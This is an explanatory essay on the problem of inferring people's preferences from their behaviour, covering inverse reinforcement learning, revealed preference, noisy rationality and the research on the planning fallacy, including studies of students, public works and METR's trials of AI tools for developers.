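# The planning fallacy, hyperbolic discounting and the problem of inferring human preferences

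## Inferring what people want from what they do

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do. Economists use it to judge whether a tax change would leave people better off, and engineers use it to build software that suits its users. It goes wrong when people regularly act against their own wishes. For example, they may expect a job to go faster than similar jobs have gone before (the planning fallacy), or drop a plan because a nearer reward turns up (which psychologists often explain by hyperbolic discounting). *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit, and regrets smoking. An observer who sees only the smoking might wrongly infer that this person doesn't want to quit.

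Suppose a person smokes every day but talks about quitting. Perhaps they prefer smoking and don't mean what they say, or perhaps they would rather not smoke but fail to act on that preference. Both explanations predict that they will keep smoking, so watching them for another month won't show which is right. As Evans and colleagues point out, a model can predict a person's actions well and still be wrong about what the person values. A helpful assistant would order more cigarettes if the first explanation were right, but nicotine patches if the second were.

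### Reward function, policy and planner

Three terms make the disagreement exact. A *reward function* is a numerical description of how much a person values each outcome or action; economists usually call it a utility function. A *policy* is a rule for what the person does, or with what probability, in each situation. One line of the smoker's policy might read "after breakfast, light a cigarette with probability 0.97". Whatever turns the reward function into the policy is the *planner*, and it includes the person's beliefs, errors and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write the relation as an equation:

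policy = planner(reward function)

A person's planner turns their reward function into behaviour. An observer sees the behaviour and must infer the reward function that produced it. If a smoker's planner always chooses what the reward function ranks highest, the reward function must rank smoking above abstaining, but it may well rank abstaining higher if the planner chooses whatever is immediately available. The conclusion therefore depends at least as much on the assumed planner as on the observed smoking. The assumption about the planner has to come from something other than the behaviour, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

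For some purposes, a machine can simply copy a person's policy without inferring a reward function. But the copy repeats the person's bad habits, such as smoking, and gives little guidance in situations where nobody has watched the person act. A reward function carries over to new situations, and it lets a machine do better than the person it learned from.

People seem to infer each other's goals all the time by running a planner backwards. In 2009, Chris Baker and colleagues proposed that humans read other minds by assuming that others act sensibly given their goals, and reasoning back from the actions to the goals. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) builds on this work.

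### Two traditions with the same task

Economists were the first to work on inferring what people want from what they do, and they call their approach *revealed preference*. In 1938 Paul Samuelson tried to rid economics of utility, which most of his colleagues thought nobody could measure, and to base the theory of demand on observable choices alone. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces what followed. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that suitable restrictions on choices yield everything that the older theory of utility had implied about demand. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices, so economists could use Samuelson's approach to calculate the utility he had wanted to eliminate.

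Samuelson's most radical idea was that preferring something just means choosing it. On that view, the smoker prefers smoking, and there is no further question about what the smoker wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that economists have largely not adopted this view, but Beck thinks it still influences them considerably.

The more usual version treats choices as evidence of something in the person's mind. Rubinstein and Salant's *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (2008) lists three assumptions this requires: the person sees the options for what they are, their choices are consistent with maximising some ranking, and that ranking is the one they actually hold. An observer can check consistency: someone who picks A from a menu that contains B should not pick B from another menu that contains A. No such check can test the last assumption, as the paper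 shows with an extreme case. Someone has a clear idea of what would make them happy but, because of a fault in their "operating system", always picks whatever makes them least happy. Their choices pass every test of consistency, but an economist would infer the reverse of their true ranking. The smoker is a milder case, since smoking every day is also consistent.

Machine learning researchers came to the same task through robotics. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward function that the programmer supplies. For chess, the reward can simply be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, but nobody knows how to write a reward function for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell therefore took up the reverse problem, which they defined as "extracting a reward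 function given observed, optimal behavior". The term *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) now covers any inference of a reward function from behaviour, given an assumption about the planner. The original definition assumes that the planner behaves optimally.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows in detail that the two fields developed separately but arrived at much the same mathematics. Economists mostly infer preferences to predict what people would do, and how they would fare, under untried conditions. Denmark, for example, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has hardly varied it, so past data don't directly show what a lower tax would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues inferred Danish drivers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed how they would behave under other rates. They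 concluded that a lower car tax with a higher fuel tax would leave most Danes better off. Engineers infer preferences so that a machine can act on them. Google Maps used a model with 360 million parameters to infer travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, and improved the quality of its suggested routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published use of inverse reinforcement learning. Both the tax advice and the suggested routes depend on how accurate the inferred preferences are.

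### Noisy rationality

Real people lapse now and then, and a planner that never errs gives every lapse a probability of zero. Both traditions therefore soften the assumption. They suppose that people choose better options more often and err only at random. This is *noisy rationality*, or Boltzmann rationality, after the physicist whose formula for the energies of molecules has the same shape:

P(action) is proportional to exp(α × value of the action)

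Dividing this expression by its sum over all available actions gives the probability of each action. α measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At α = 0 every action is equally likely, and as α grows the person comes closer to picking the best option every time.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes how to work backward from a choice to a reward function using Bayesian reasoning. For each candidate reward function, the observer calculates how probable the choice would be if that function were correct, multiplies this by how plausible the function was beforehand, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The method is very general. Even switching off a robot counts as a choice, because the person could have left it running, and it is evidence that stopping was better than whatever the robot was about to do. *Rationalizing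 Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) calls the Boltzmann formula the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning. Developers also use its two-option form to train language models on people's comparisons of answers, as explained in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026).

Take a person who has tea on 8 occasions out of 10 and coffee on the other 2. Dividing the formula for tea by the formula for coffee cancels the sum underneath, and leaves

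P(tea) / P(coffee) = exp(α × (value of tea − value of coffee)) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4

Taking logarithms, the value of tea exceeds the value of coffee by ln(4)/α, or about 1.39/α.

The choices depend only on the difference between the two values, so they don't show whether this person enjoys both drinks or can barely stand either. They also don't determine the size of the difference. As Pitis notes, choices determine only the product of α and the scale of the rewards. If all the values double and α halves, every probability stays the same. Setting the scale requires a unit such as money. If the person takes each drink half the time once coffee costs 30 cents less, the preference for tea is worth 30 cents, and α is about 4.6 per dollar.

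IRL usually treats the two coffees as slips. An economist would more likely say that the person chose the best drink all ten times, for reasons the observer couldn't see. In an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, whom Beck discusses, an agent drinks coffee one day for the taste and tea the next to stay calm for an important meeting. If such hidden reasons follow a Gumbel distribution, they lead to exactly the same formula as slips. An observer can't tell from data of this kind whether the person slipped or had a hidden reason.

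The psychologist Duncan Luce worked out the core of the argument for the exponential form in 1959. It assumes that the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their values, whatever other options are available. The odds of tea against coffee, times the odds of coffee against water, must equal the odds of tea against water. Adding differences in value therefore has to multiply odds, and if better options are always likelier to be chosen, only an exponential does that. The assumption that other options don't matter is open to doubt. If coffee has a 20 per cent chance of being chosen over tea, adding a second, indistinguishable tea lowers that chance to 11 per cent under the formula, though nobody's taste has changed. Economists have known about this defect for decades and can repair it by grouping similar options together, but that doesn't help with the case of the smoker.

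### Errors that always point the same way

Suppose now that the tea drinker prefers coffee but wrongly believes that the office machine puts sugar in it. The record is still 8 teas and 2 coffees, so the inferred value of tea is still 1.39/α higher than that of coffee. A thousand observations, 800 of them teas, would give the same estimate with more confidence.

No choice of α fixes this problem. For every α above zero, the better of two options has a probability of more than one half, so the drink the person chooses more often always gets the higher inferred value. Assuming that the person is less rational doesn't help, because a smaller α makes 1.39/α larger and so increases the supposed preference for tea. The error is worse for the smoker. With one day off in thirty, the inferred value of smoking exceeds that of abstaining by ln(29)/α, or about 3.37/α, which is well over twice the tea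 drinker's preference for tea (if both have the same α and scale).

Random errors scatter, so with enough observations the estimate settles on the true values. A *systematic bias* tends in the same direction each time, so more observations don't average it out. Noisy rationality has a parameter for random errors but none for biases. Horter and colleagues make the same point about language models, noting that a fixed α treats people's departures from their real preferences as uniform noise. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out a related problem, which is that a noisily rational person would have to estimate the value of every option perfectly and err only when choosing. Much human error happens earlier, in the estimating.

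The formula is still useful. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that it describes people better than perfect rationality does on various data sets, and it is probably accurate enough for commuters who know their town. But it leads to wrong conclusions about what people want when their errors are systematic.

### A false belief or a changing valuation

Evans and colleagues model two kinds of regular error, and it helps to see where each one enters. The "value" in the formula is itself a sum. For each possible outcome of an action, the person multiplies three things and then adds up the results:

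probability of the outcome × weight for how far off it is × reward

When someone acts on a false belief, an observer who assumes the belief is true can infer the wrong preferences. In another of Thoma's examples, Sam mistakes wasabi paste for avocado and eats a full spoon of it. The theory of consumer choice usually assumes that people's beliefs about their options are correct, so an observer who follows it will conclude that Sam likes eating spoonfuls of wasabi, even though Sam's reward function is ordinary. The planning fallacy is the main example of this kind of error. Someone who begins a two-week job ten days before the deadline may care about the deadline as much as anyone but have underestimated how long the job would take. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) observe in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* that modelling people as noisily rational cannot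 correct for this error.

The other kind of error is in the weight a person gives to later outcomes, and it can occur even when all their beliefs about the world are right. In the evening, a smoker ranks good health above the next morning's cigarette. In the morning, with the packet on the table, the ranking reverses, and by evening it has reversed again. Hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight falls steeply over short delays and slowly over long ones, is the main formal account of such reversals. What the smoker wants therefore depends on the time of day, and an observer who looks only in the mornings will get a one-sided answer.

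A rough way to tell the two apart is to give the person the facts and see whether their behavior changes. Sam puts down the spoon on hearing the word "wasabi", but the smoker read the warning on the packet years ago and still smokes. The test is imperfect because people also have beliefs about themselves. Someone who sincerely expects to quit next Monday, and has expected it every week since spring, has both a valuation that keeps changing and a false belief about what it will be on Monday.

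## The planning fallacy and the size of the error

In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) noticed that scientists and writers keep underestimating how long a project will take, even when many of their earlier projects have run late. They called this the *planning fallacy*. They thought wishful thinking explained some cases, but pointed out that people often underestimate even when they face a penalty for it. Their text began as a technical report for the US defence department's research agency and became a journal article in 1979, the year later authors usually give for the term.

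### Knowing that similar work ran late

To commit the planning fallacy, a planner must know that similar tasks took longer, a condition that everyday use of the term tends to drop. A carpenter who has fitted twenty kitchens, each in about three weeks, and still promises the next one in two commits the fallacy. If a first kitchen is promised in two weeks and takes three, the carpenter has made a bad forecast but had no record to go by. Kahneman and Tversky traced the fallacy to forecasting from the details of the plan (the *inside view*) instead of from how similar cases turned out (the *outside view*).

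Lateness alone doesn't prove the fallacy. A project may be late because of bad luck or because the builder quoted a date that nobody believed. *Backward planning*, a 2016 paper by Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, distinguishes the planning fallacy from the simpler tendency to underestimate how long tasks take. To demonstrate the fallacy, a researcher needs three numbers from the same person: how long similar tasks took, how long the person thinks this one will take, and how long it does take. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Roger Buehler says that the best evidence comes from studies that collect all three.

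In 2003 Dan Lovallo and Kahneman widened the definition to cover the tendency to underestimate the time, costs and risks of planned actions and to overestimate their benefits. A railway that opens on schedule and within budget but carries half the expected passengers fits the wider definition but not the narrower one.

### Five studies of students

Most of what psychologists know about the size of the error in personal tasks goes back to five studies by Buehler, Griffin and Ross, reported in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). In the first, they telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were close to finishing an honours thesis. Each student gave a best estimate of the submission date, then a date assuming everything went as well as it possibly could, and another assuming everything went as badly as it could. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis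 came in.

The students' best estimates averaged 33.9 days and their worst-case estimates 48.6 days, but they took an average of 55.5 days. About 30 per cent of them (11 of the 37) submitted by their best estimate, and fewer than half by their worst case. The figures that textbooks and websites usually repeat are right, but the averages cover only 33 students, because the other four still hadn't submitted when the researchers stopped keeping records two semesters later. Had those four finished, the average completion time would have been higher.

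The errors were also lopsided. Many students finished within five or ten days of their prediction and some finished much later, but hardly anyone finished much earlier. The predictions were still quite informative, since students who expected to take longer generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

The second study used ordinary tasks, because a thesis is unusual and has no firm deadline. Buehler and his colleagues asked 104 students to name one piece of schoolwork and one other job, such as fixing a bicycle, that they intended to finish within a week. Almost half of these jobs were unfinished after a week. To test whether students were only trying to look good, the researchers told some of them in advance that their predictions would be checked. Those students were just as optimistic as the others. The students also seemed to believe their predictions,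 since on average they were 74 per cent sure of finishing the schoolwork by the predicted time, but only 37 per cent did.

In the third study, 78 students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. They talked mostly about their plans and rarely about their past. In the fourth, 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour, and the computer logged when they finished. The table gives the results for these four studies. For the fourth, it includes only the students whom the researchers left to predict in their own way.

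| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
| Schoolwork planned for the week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37% |
| Other jobs planned for the week | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43% |
| School project, thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 44% |
| Computer tutorial | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% |

People can miss their own predictions and still meet their deadlines. In the second study, 62 students had an external deadline for their schoolwork, on average 12.9 days away. On average, they predicted that they would finish in 5.9 days and took 11.0. Only 39 per cent finished by the time they had predicted, but 81 per cent met the deadline. A teacher who looked only at the submission dates would see a fairly punctual class, and would not know that most of the students had expected to finish much sooner. An observer needs to know what people predicted as well as what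 they did to detect the planning fallacy.

The fourth study comes closest to testing the strict definition, because it also asked students when they had finished similar assignments. They recalled finishing about 1.3 days before the deadline. One group recalled this just before predicting, and still predicted 5.3 days on average. Another group also had to work out when they would finish this assignment if they followed their usual habits, and to imagine how that might happen. Their average prediction was 7.0 days, which matched the time they took. But their individual predictions were no more accurate, missing by 1.9 days on average against 1.8 for the control group, because some students were now too pessimistic.

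Predictions based simply on the students' remembered record would have been far too pessimistic, as Buehler and colleagues acknowledge, and this is awkward for the theory. Half the students had a week and half had two, so finishing 1.3 days before the deadline, as they usually did, would have meant finishing on about the ninth day on average. They finished on about the seventh. They were right to expect to do better than usual, but they overestimated how much better.

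### What other people expect

The fifth study tested whether outsiders share students' optimism about when they will finish their work. Buehler and colleagues recruited 123 observers and assigned three to each of the 41 students who had predicted in their own way when they would finish the tutorial. Every observer saw the student's deadline and prediction. Some also read the student's plans, some the student's account of past assignments, and some both.

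The students predicted that they would take 5.5 days and took 6.8, while the observers expected them to take 8.5. Even observers who had read only the plans expected 8.0 days. So the observers erred in the opposite direction, and they were no more accurate overall, missing by 2.7 days on average. This matters for inferring preferences because anyone inferring them is also an outsider. Someone who leaves six days for a job may well expect to need five, but an observer who expects it to take nine could wrongly conclude that the person accepts being late.

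### Confidence, taxes and later studies

In 1995 the same three researchers reported a study in which students named dates by which they thought they were 50, 75 and 99 per cent likely to finish a project. If the students had judged their uncertainty correctly, about half would have finished by the first date and nearly all by the last. Only 13 per cent finished by the first date, 19 per cent by the second and 45 per cent by the third.

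Taxpayers make the same error as students. In a survey that Buehler, Griffin and Heather MacDonald published in 1997, Canadian taxpayers posted their tax forms about a week later than they had predicted. This was the planning fallacy in the strict sense, because they correctly remembered when they had posted their forms in earlier years and still expected to be quicker this time.

Newer work supports the pattern but suggests that people may know their own record more vaguely than the strict definition implies. In two studies with 322 participants, Friesdorf (2020), in *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, asked people how their past projects had compared with their predictions. On average, they reported finishing only slightly late. Those who were aware of running late were no less optimistic about the next project. If people remember long delays as slight ones, part of the error comes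 from mistaken beliefs about the past rather than a refusal to use it. Buehler supervised this dissertation and co-wrote most of the other studies of personal tasks described here, so the evidence is less independent than the number of studies suggests.

### Groups and public works

Groups make the same mistake. In 1970 J. B. Kidd found that professional engineers consistently underestimated how long teams would take to overhaul equipment in power stations. In 2005 Lawrence Sanna and colleagues reported three studies of group tasks, in which people were more optimistic when they thought of the deadline as far away than when they thought of it as approaching fast.

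The most famous examples are buildings. Planners in 1957 expected the Sydney Opera House to open in 1963 at a cost of $7 million, but a reduced version opened in 1973 for $102 million. Such cases are memorable because they are extreme, so they are a poor guide to the typical project. Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl provided a better guide in 2002 by comparing forecast and final costs for 258 transport projects. Almost nine in ten cost more than forecast. The average overrun was 28 per cent overall, and about 45 per cent for railways, 34 per cent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 per cent for roads.

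In 2005 they studied benefits. Passenger numbers on 27 railway projects averaged about half of what planners had forecast. Traffic on 183 road projects was slightly higher than forecast. The wide definition therefore fits railways well, but it fits roads only on costs.

It is hard to say how much of this is the planning fallacy, because an official forecast may not be what anybody believes. People who want a railway built have a reason to understate its cost. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues concluded in 2002 that the forecasters were mostly lying, partly because costs had been underestimated by about as much for seventy years, and honest forecasters should have learned from their mistakes. That argument is weaker than it looks, since the planning fallacy is itself a failure to learn from such mistakes. But the data can't rule out lying either, because they show how wrong the forecasts were,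 not whether the forecasters believed them.

Software projects overrun to a similar degree. In a 2003 review of industry surveys, Kjetil Moløkken and Magne Jørgensen found that 60 to 80 per cent of projects exceeded their planned effort or schedule, with an average overrun of 30 to 40 per cent. A widely quoted consultancy report had put the average cost overrun at 89 per cent.

### Programmers who misjudged their tools

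A trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a related error among programmers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on large software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI tools. The researchers then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

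The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent, but it increased their time by 19 per cent, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. Afterwards they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20 per cent. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate. Economists predicted a 39 per cent reduction in time, and machine learning researchers predicted 38 per cent.

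This error concerns the difference a tool makes rather than the length of the job, so it isn't quite the planning fallacy. The developers were fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. Yet doing the work barely changed their belief about the tool's effect. A developer completes each task only once, and so never sees how long it would have taken the other way.

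The trial also shows how such a belief makes it harder to infer preferences. The developers mostly used AI on the tasks that allowed it, although they didn't have to. The hours they worked fit three explanations. They may not have cared about speed, they may have cared about it but been wrong about how AI affected it, or they may have knowingly given up some speed for comfort, since some of them told Becker and colleagues that working with AI took less effort.

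The slowdown was measured only in experienced developers using the tools of early 2025 on large projects they knew well. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten who had also taken part in the first trial, AI cut working time by an estimated 18 per cent, with a confidence interval from a 38 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase. Among the newcomers, the estimated cut was 4 per cent, with an interval from a 15 per cent cut to a 9 per cent increase. METR considers both estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

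METR has since tried two other methods. In a survey of 349 technical workers published in May (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other subgroup, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published in November, describes a pilot that gave everyone the same task so that people could not choose their own. With the newer of two AI models, people needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older one.

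AI tools have improved a great deal, so the 19 per cent figure shouldn't be applied to current ones. We can't tell from the survey or the pilot whether developers still misjudge the effect, because the survey collected only beliefs and the pilot's result concerns only performance. As far as METR knows, the 2025 trial is the only study to have measured both in the same people.

### When the error shrinks or reverses

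No single correction factor fits all these results. In the student studies, a thesis took 64 per cent longer than predicted, the week's schoolwork and other jobs about 84 per cent longer, and the computer tutorial 24 per cent longer. An observer who knows that someone tends to be optimistic still has to find out by how much, and for which kind of task.

People often overestimate how long short tasks will take. *From Origami to Software Development*, a 2012 review of research on time predictions by Torleif Halkjelsvik and Magne Jørgensen, describes a tendency to overestimate small tasks and underestimate large ones. This can happen without any optimism, because people who are unsure how long a job will take may guess close to the time a typical job takes. If their typical job takes half an hour, they'll guess too high for a five-minute job and too low for a three-hour one.

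That seems to contradict Buehler's claim, in the SPSP summary, that the fallacy appears even in small household chores. This may be partly because researchers measure different things. In laboratory studies of short tasks, researchers usually ask people how many minutes of work a job will take, whereas Buehler and his colleagues mostly ask on what day they will finish it. The computer tutorial took about an hour, and students finished it more than a day later than they had predicted. With so little work involved, they must have misjudged when they would get round to it, and that error may owe as much to putting things off as to poor estimates of the work. Someone could therefore overestimate how many minutes a chore will take and still finish it later than they predicted.

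Peetz (2006), in *Planning for the close and distant future*, found that tasks close in time prompt more concrete thoughts, which make people more optimistic, and more thoughts about possible problems, which make them less so. The two effects appeared to cancel out. In 2006 Stephanie Pezzo, Mark Pezzo and Eric Stone found no optimistic bias among people who made their predictions anonymously, which suggests that some optimism is meant to impress others. But students in Buehler's second study were just as optimistic when they knew that researchers would check, which is evidence that the wish to impress is not the full explanation.

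### Whether a prediction changes the work

A prediction could also affect when the work gets done. Someone who predicts they will be done by Tuesday may start sooner because they said so. In that case, they finish earlier than they would have after a realistic prediction, even if they miss Tuesday.

In *Finishing on time*, Buehler, Peetz and Griffin (2010) ran four experiments to test whether people's predictions affect when they finish a task. They led some participants to predict an early finish and others a late one by using anchoring, in which an arbitrary starting value pulls people's estimates towards it. Then they recorded when the participants started or finished. The predictions affected finishing times for tasks that people do in one continuous session, but not for tasks that need several sessions. Buehler, Peetz and Griffin infer that a prediction helps people to get started, and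 that its influence fades over a long project.

The 1994 tutorial study fits this only loosely. Students who connected their past habits with the assignment predicted finishing times a day and a half later than the control group's, but the two groups finished at almost the same time, after 7.0 and 6.8 days. An hour-long tutorial looks like a one-session task, so according to the later findings, the predictions should have had some effect on when students finished. With about forty students in each group, Buehler and colleagues could easily have missed a small effect. The deadline had a much larger effect, with students finishing after 4.3 days on average when they had one week and 9.1 days when they had two.

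## Why people's plans are too optimistic

Suppose a student plans to finish a thesis in five weeks but takes eight. The student may have been mistaken, named an early date to please a supervisor, or believed the early date because it was pleasant to believe. Psychologists and economists have proposed explanations of each kind. Any of them could produce the same written plan, so an observer who wants to know how much the student cares about finishing has to decide which one applies.

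### The inside view

Kahneman and Tversky blamed the inside view, in which a planner imagines the steps of a job from start to finish and works out when the last one will be over. Each step looks likely to go well, but a delay in any of them can delay the whole job. If a job has ten steps, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of going to plan, all ten go to plan only 35 per cent of the time. The planner also can't list every illness or broken printer that might cause a delay. An estimate based on how long similar jobs took, which is called the outside view, already includes such delays. If this explanation is right, a student who plans this way wants to finish on time and honestly expects to, but is mistaken about how long the work will take.

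Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a project. On average, 71 per cent of a student's thoughts were plans for the project. Only 3 per cent were about what might go wrong, and 7 per cent were about past projects, mostly ones that had gone well. Students who finished on time were no more likely to have mentioned the past than those who finished late, but so few mentioned it that the comparison could easily have missed a difference.

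People may also explain their past delays away. In the same study, 60 students described one occasion when they had finished a project late and one when a friend had. Raters scored the explanations on seven-point scales and judged the students' reasons for their own delays to be more temporary (4.7 against 3.8) and more specific to that one project (4.2 against 3.6) than their reasons for their friends' delays. A student might, for example, blame a broken computer for their own late essay but procrastination for a friend's. Someone who thinks this way can remember their past delays and still see no reason to expect another. The students chose which delays to describe, though, so they may have picked ones that really were unusual.

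The best test is the experiment with the computer tutorial, in which recalling past assignments didn't reduce students' optimism, but connecting them with the present one removed it on average. Only five of the 40 students who had to make that connection mentioned the past when they wrote down their thoughts, and the group's predictions were unrelated to how early they said they usually finished. These students had to imagine a plausible way of finishing at their usual time, and perhaps imagining a gloomier story was enough to remove the optimism. Buehler and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule this out, since no group imagined such a story without thinking of the past. The experiment is therefore better evidence that predictions depend on the story people have in mind than that people can learn from their record.

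In the fifth study, nearly half of the outside observers mentioned the student's past, compared with one of the 41 students, and the observers were about four times as likely to mention possible problems. Even observers who saw only the student's plans were pessimistic, so reading a plan is apparently not enough to make someone believe it, and the optimism may come from having to carry it out.

### Faulty memories

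In 2005 Michael Roy, Nicholas Christenfeld and Craig McKenzie proposed that people do consult their experience but misremember it. If a job took three hours and I remember two, I'll predict two for the next one. The error is again in a belief, but this time one about the past, and the reasoning from it may be sound. As Friesdorf summarises their evidence, people overestimate the length of tasks that take a few minutes and underestimate that of longer ones, both when they predict and when they remember. The inside view doesn't easily explain why the error reverses for short tasks.

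A 1998 study of pianists by Boltz, Kupperman and Dunne fits this account fairly well. The pianists estimated how long they would take to play pieces that lasted about three minutes. They overestimated the time for recently learned pieces by 48 per cent, but underestimated the time for the pieces they had practised most by 19 per cent.

For projects that take days, faulty memory explains less. The tutorial students predicted finishing too early, but if they had relied on their memories, they would have predicted finishing too late. In the fourth experiment in *Backward planning*, 125 people predicted that their projects would need 17.4 hours of work on average, and afterwards reported 17.3, but they finished about a day closer to the deadline than they had expected. They seem to have known how much work there was but not when they would do it. The reported hours also came from memory, so this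 evidence isn't decisive.

Friesdorf asked people how late they had finished earlier projects compared with their own predictions. For the most part, their answers didn't differ reliably from how late they finished the next one. This is evidence against a large memory error, although it compares several remembered projects with a single new one. People's reports of their record also vary a good deal. In an informal survey by Buehler and colleagues, students said they had finished 68 per cent of their projects later than expected, while students in Friesdorf's first study put it at 36 per cent.

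### Wanting to finish and wanting to impress

Wanting something can make it seem more likely. In 1997, Byram tested whether this happens with time predictions by asking 66 people how long they would take to fold an origami figure and offering about half of them up to $4 for being fast. The people offered money predicted 6.7 minutes on average and the others predicted 10.1, but both groups took 9.8 minutes.

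The Canadian tax survey shows a similar pattern outside the laboratory. The median taxpayer who expected a refund planned to post the form 27.6 days before the deadline and posted it 15.2 days before. For those who expected no refund, the figures were 16.9 and 12.9 days. The taxpayers expecting a refund had more reason to be early, but they missed their predictions by three times as much. An observer who took their large gap between plan and result as a sign of not caring would have been wrong.

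*On the psychology of self-prediction* discusses a related theory, published by Koehler and Poon in 2006, that people rely heavily on their present intentions when they predict their own behaviour. If this is right, a plan would be a poor forecast but good evidence of what the person wanted when they made it.

Other researchers think the error lies in what people report. Pezzo's *The social implications of planning* (2006) found no optimism in anonymous predictions, but predictions that people made aloud to an experimenter they had already met were too optimistic and corresponded less closely to how long people took. If people privately know better, they give optimistic predictions partly out of politeness to the listener.

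The wish to impress probably makes people's predictions more optimistic when someone is listening, but it can't easily explain why they are still too optimistic when nobody is. Students in the 1994 study were no less optimistic when they knew that researchers would check, but none of them was anonymous, since the researchers later telephoned anyone who hadn't finished. The people in the fourth *Backward planning* experiment typed their predictions into an online questionnaire for researchers they had never met, and they were still too optimistic.

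### Winning approval and picking the lowest estimate

A promoter who expects a railway to cost £1.4 billion may tell the government it will cost £1 billion, because the government wouldn't approve the higher figure. Bent Flyvbjerg calls this *strategic misrepresentation*. The promoter's private estimate is accurate, so an observer who treats the forecast as an honest mistake will infer that the promoter wanted to stay within budget, which may not be true.

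Overruns alone can't show what forecasters believed. A good test would compare their public forecasts with what they wrote privately, or with forecasts by people who gain nothing from a low figure. Buehler and colleagues accept that promoters may deceive, but point out that people also underestimate everyday tasks where deceit plays no part. For example, a student predicting when they will finish a thesis doesn't need a low estimate to get a project approved.

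Overruns can occur even when every forecaster is honest and unbiased. Suppose five builders estimate a job that will take 100 days. Their estimates are right on average, with random, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 20 days. The lowest of the five estimates will average about 77 days, so a client who always hires the lowest bidder will see jobs take about 30 per cent longer than promised. The client's mistake is to take the winning estimate at face value. If all the bids, including the losing ones, are right on average, choosing the lowest explains the overrun, but if the losing bids are also too low, something else is wrong.

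Selection can also happen within one person's to-do list. In the second study by Buehler and colleagues, students named tasks they intended to finish within a week, so they may have picked ones whose length they had underestimated. The overrun was much smaller in the tutorial study, where everyone had the same assigned task. The tasks differed in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't show how much selection contributed.

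### A pleasant illusion

Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker (2008), in *An Economic Model of The Planning Fallacy*, suggest that people underestimate work partly because it is pleasant to believe that little remains. An optimistic forecast makes the present better by reducing dread of the work ahead, but it also leads people to leave too much for later. In the model, people hold the belief that best balances these two effects, although they don't choose it consciously.

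Suppose a job has two halves that take ten hours each, and there are two periods in which to do it. Working for w hours in one period costs w²/2, so long stretches are disproportionately unpleasant and an even split is best. In the first period, the person bears the cost of working and also dreads the work they expect to do in the second. The total is

cost = (hours worked first)²/2 + (hours expected later)²/2 + (hours worked later)²/2

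With accurate beliefs, the person works ten hours in each period, and the cost is 50 for the work now, 50 for dread and 50 for the work later, or 150 in total. If they instead believe that the second half will take only 3 hours and 20 minutes, they expect 13 hours and 20 minutes of work in all and do half of that now, which is 6 hours and 40 minutes. That leaves 13 hours and 20 minutes of work for later, twice what they expect. The total cost is about 22 + 22 + 89 = 133. The cost of the work rises from 100 to 111, but the cost of dread falls from 50 to 22, and no other belief gives a lower total.

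The illusion grows if people also enjoy remembering that they worked little in the first period. Let m, between 0 and 1, be the weight on such memories. The best belief is then that the second half will take (1 − m)/(3 + m) of its true length, which is a third when m is 0 and zero when m is 1.

In this model the optimistic belief is false, but it satisfies the person's preference not to dread work. So the beliefs of the planner, in the formal sense, depend partly on the reward function. This means an observer can't correct the belief as a separate mistake and then infer the preferences as usual.

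Brunnermeier and colleagues compare the model with published experiments. The model implies that paying people to be fast will make them more optimistic, as in the origami experiment, and that paying them for accurate predictions will make them less optimistic, because being too optimistic then costs them money. Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald found in 1997 that paying for accurate predictions removed the bias in an experiment with anagrams. But people might respond to the payment by thinking harder, or by giving an honest answer instead of a flattering one, so the result fits three of the explanations.

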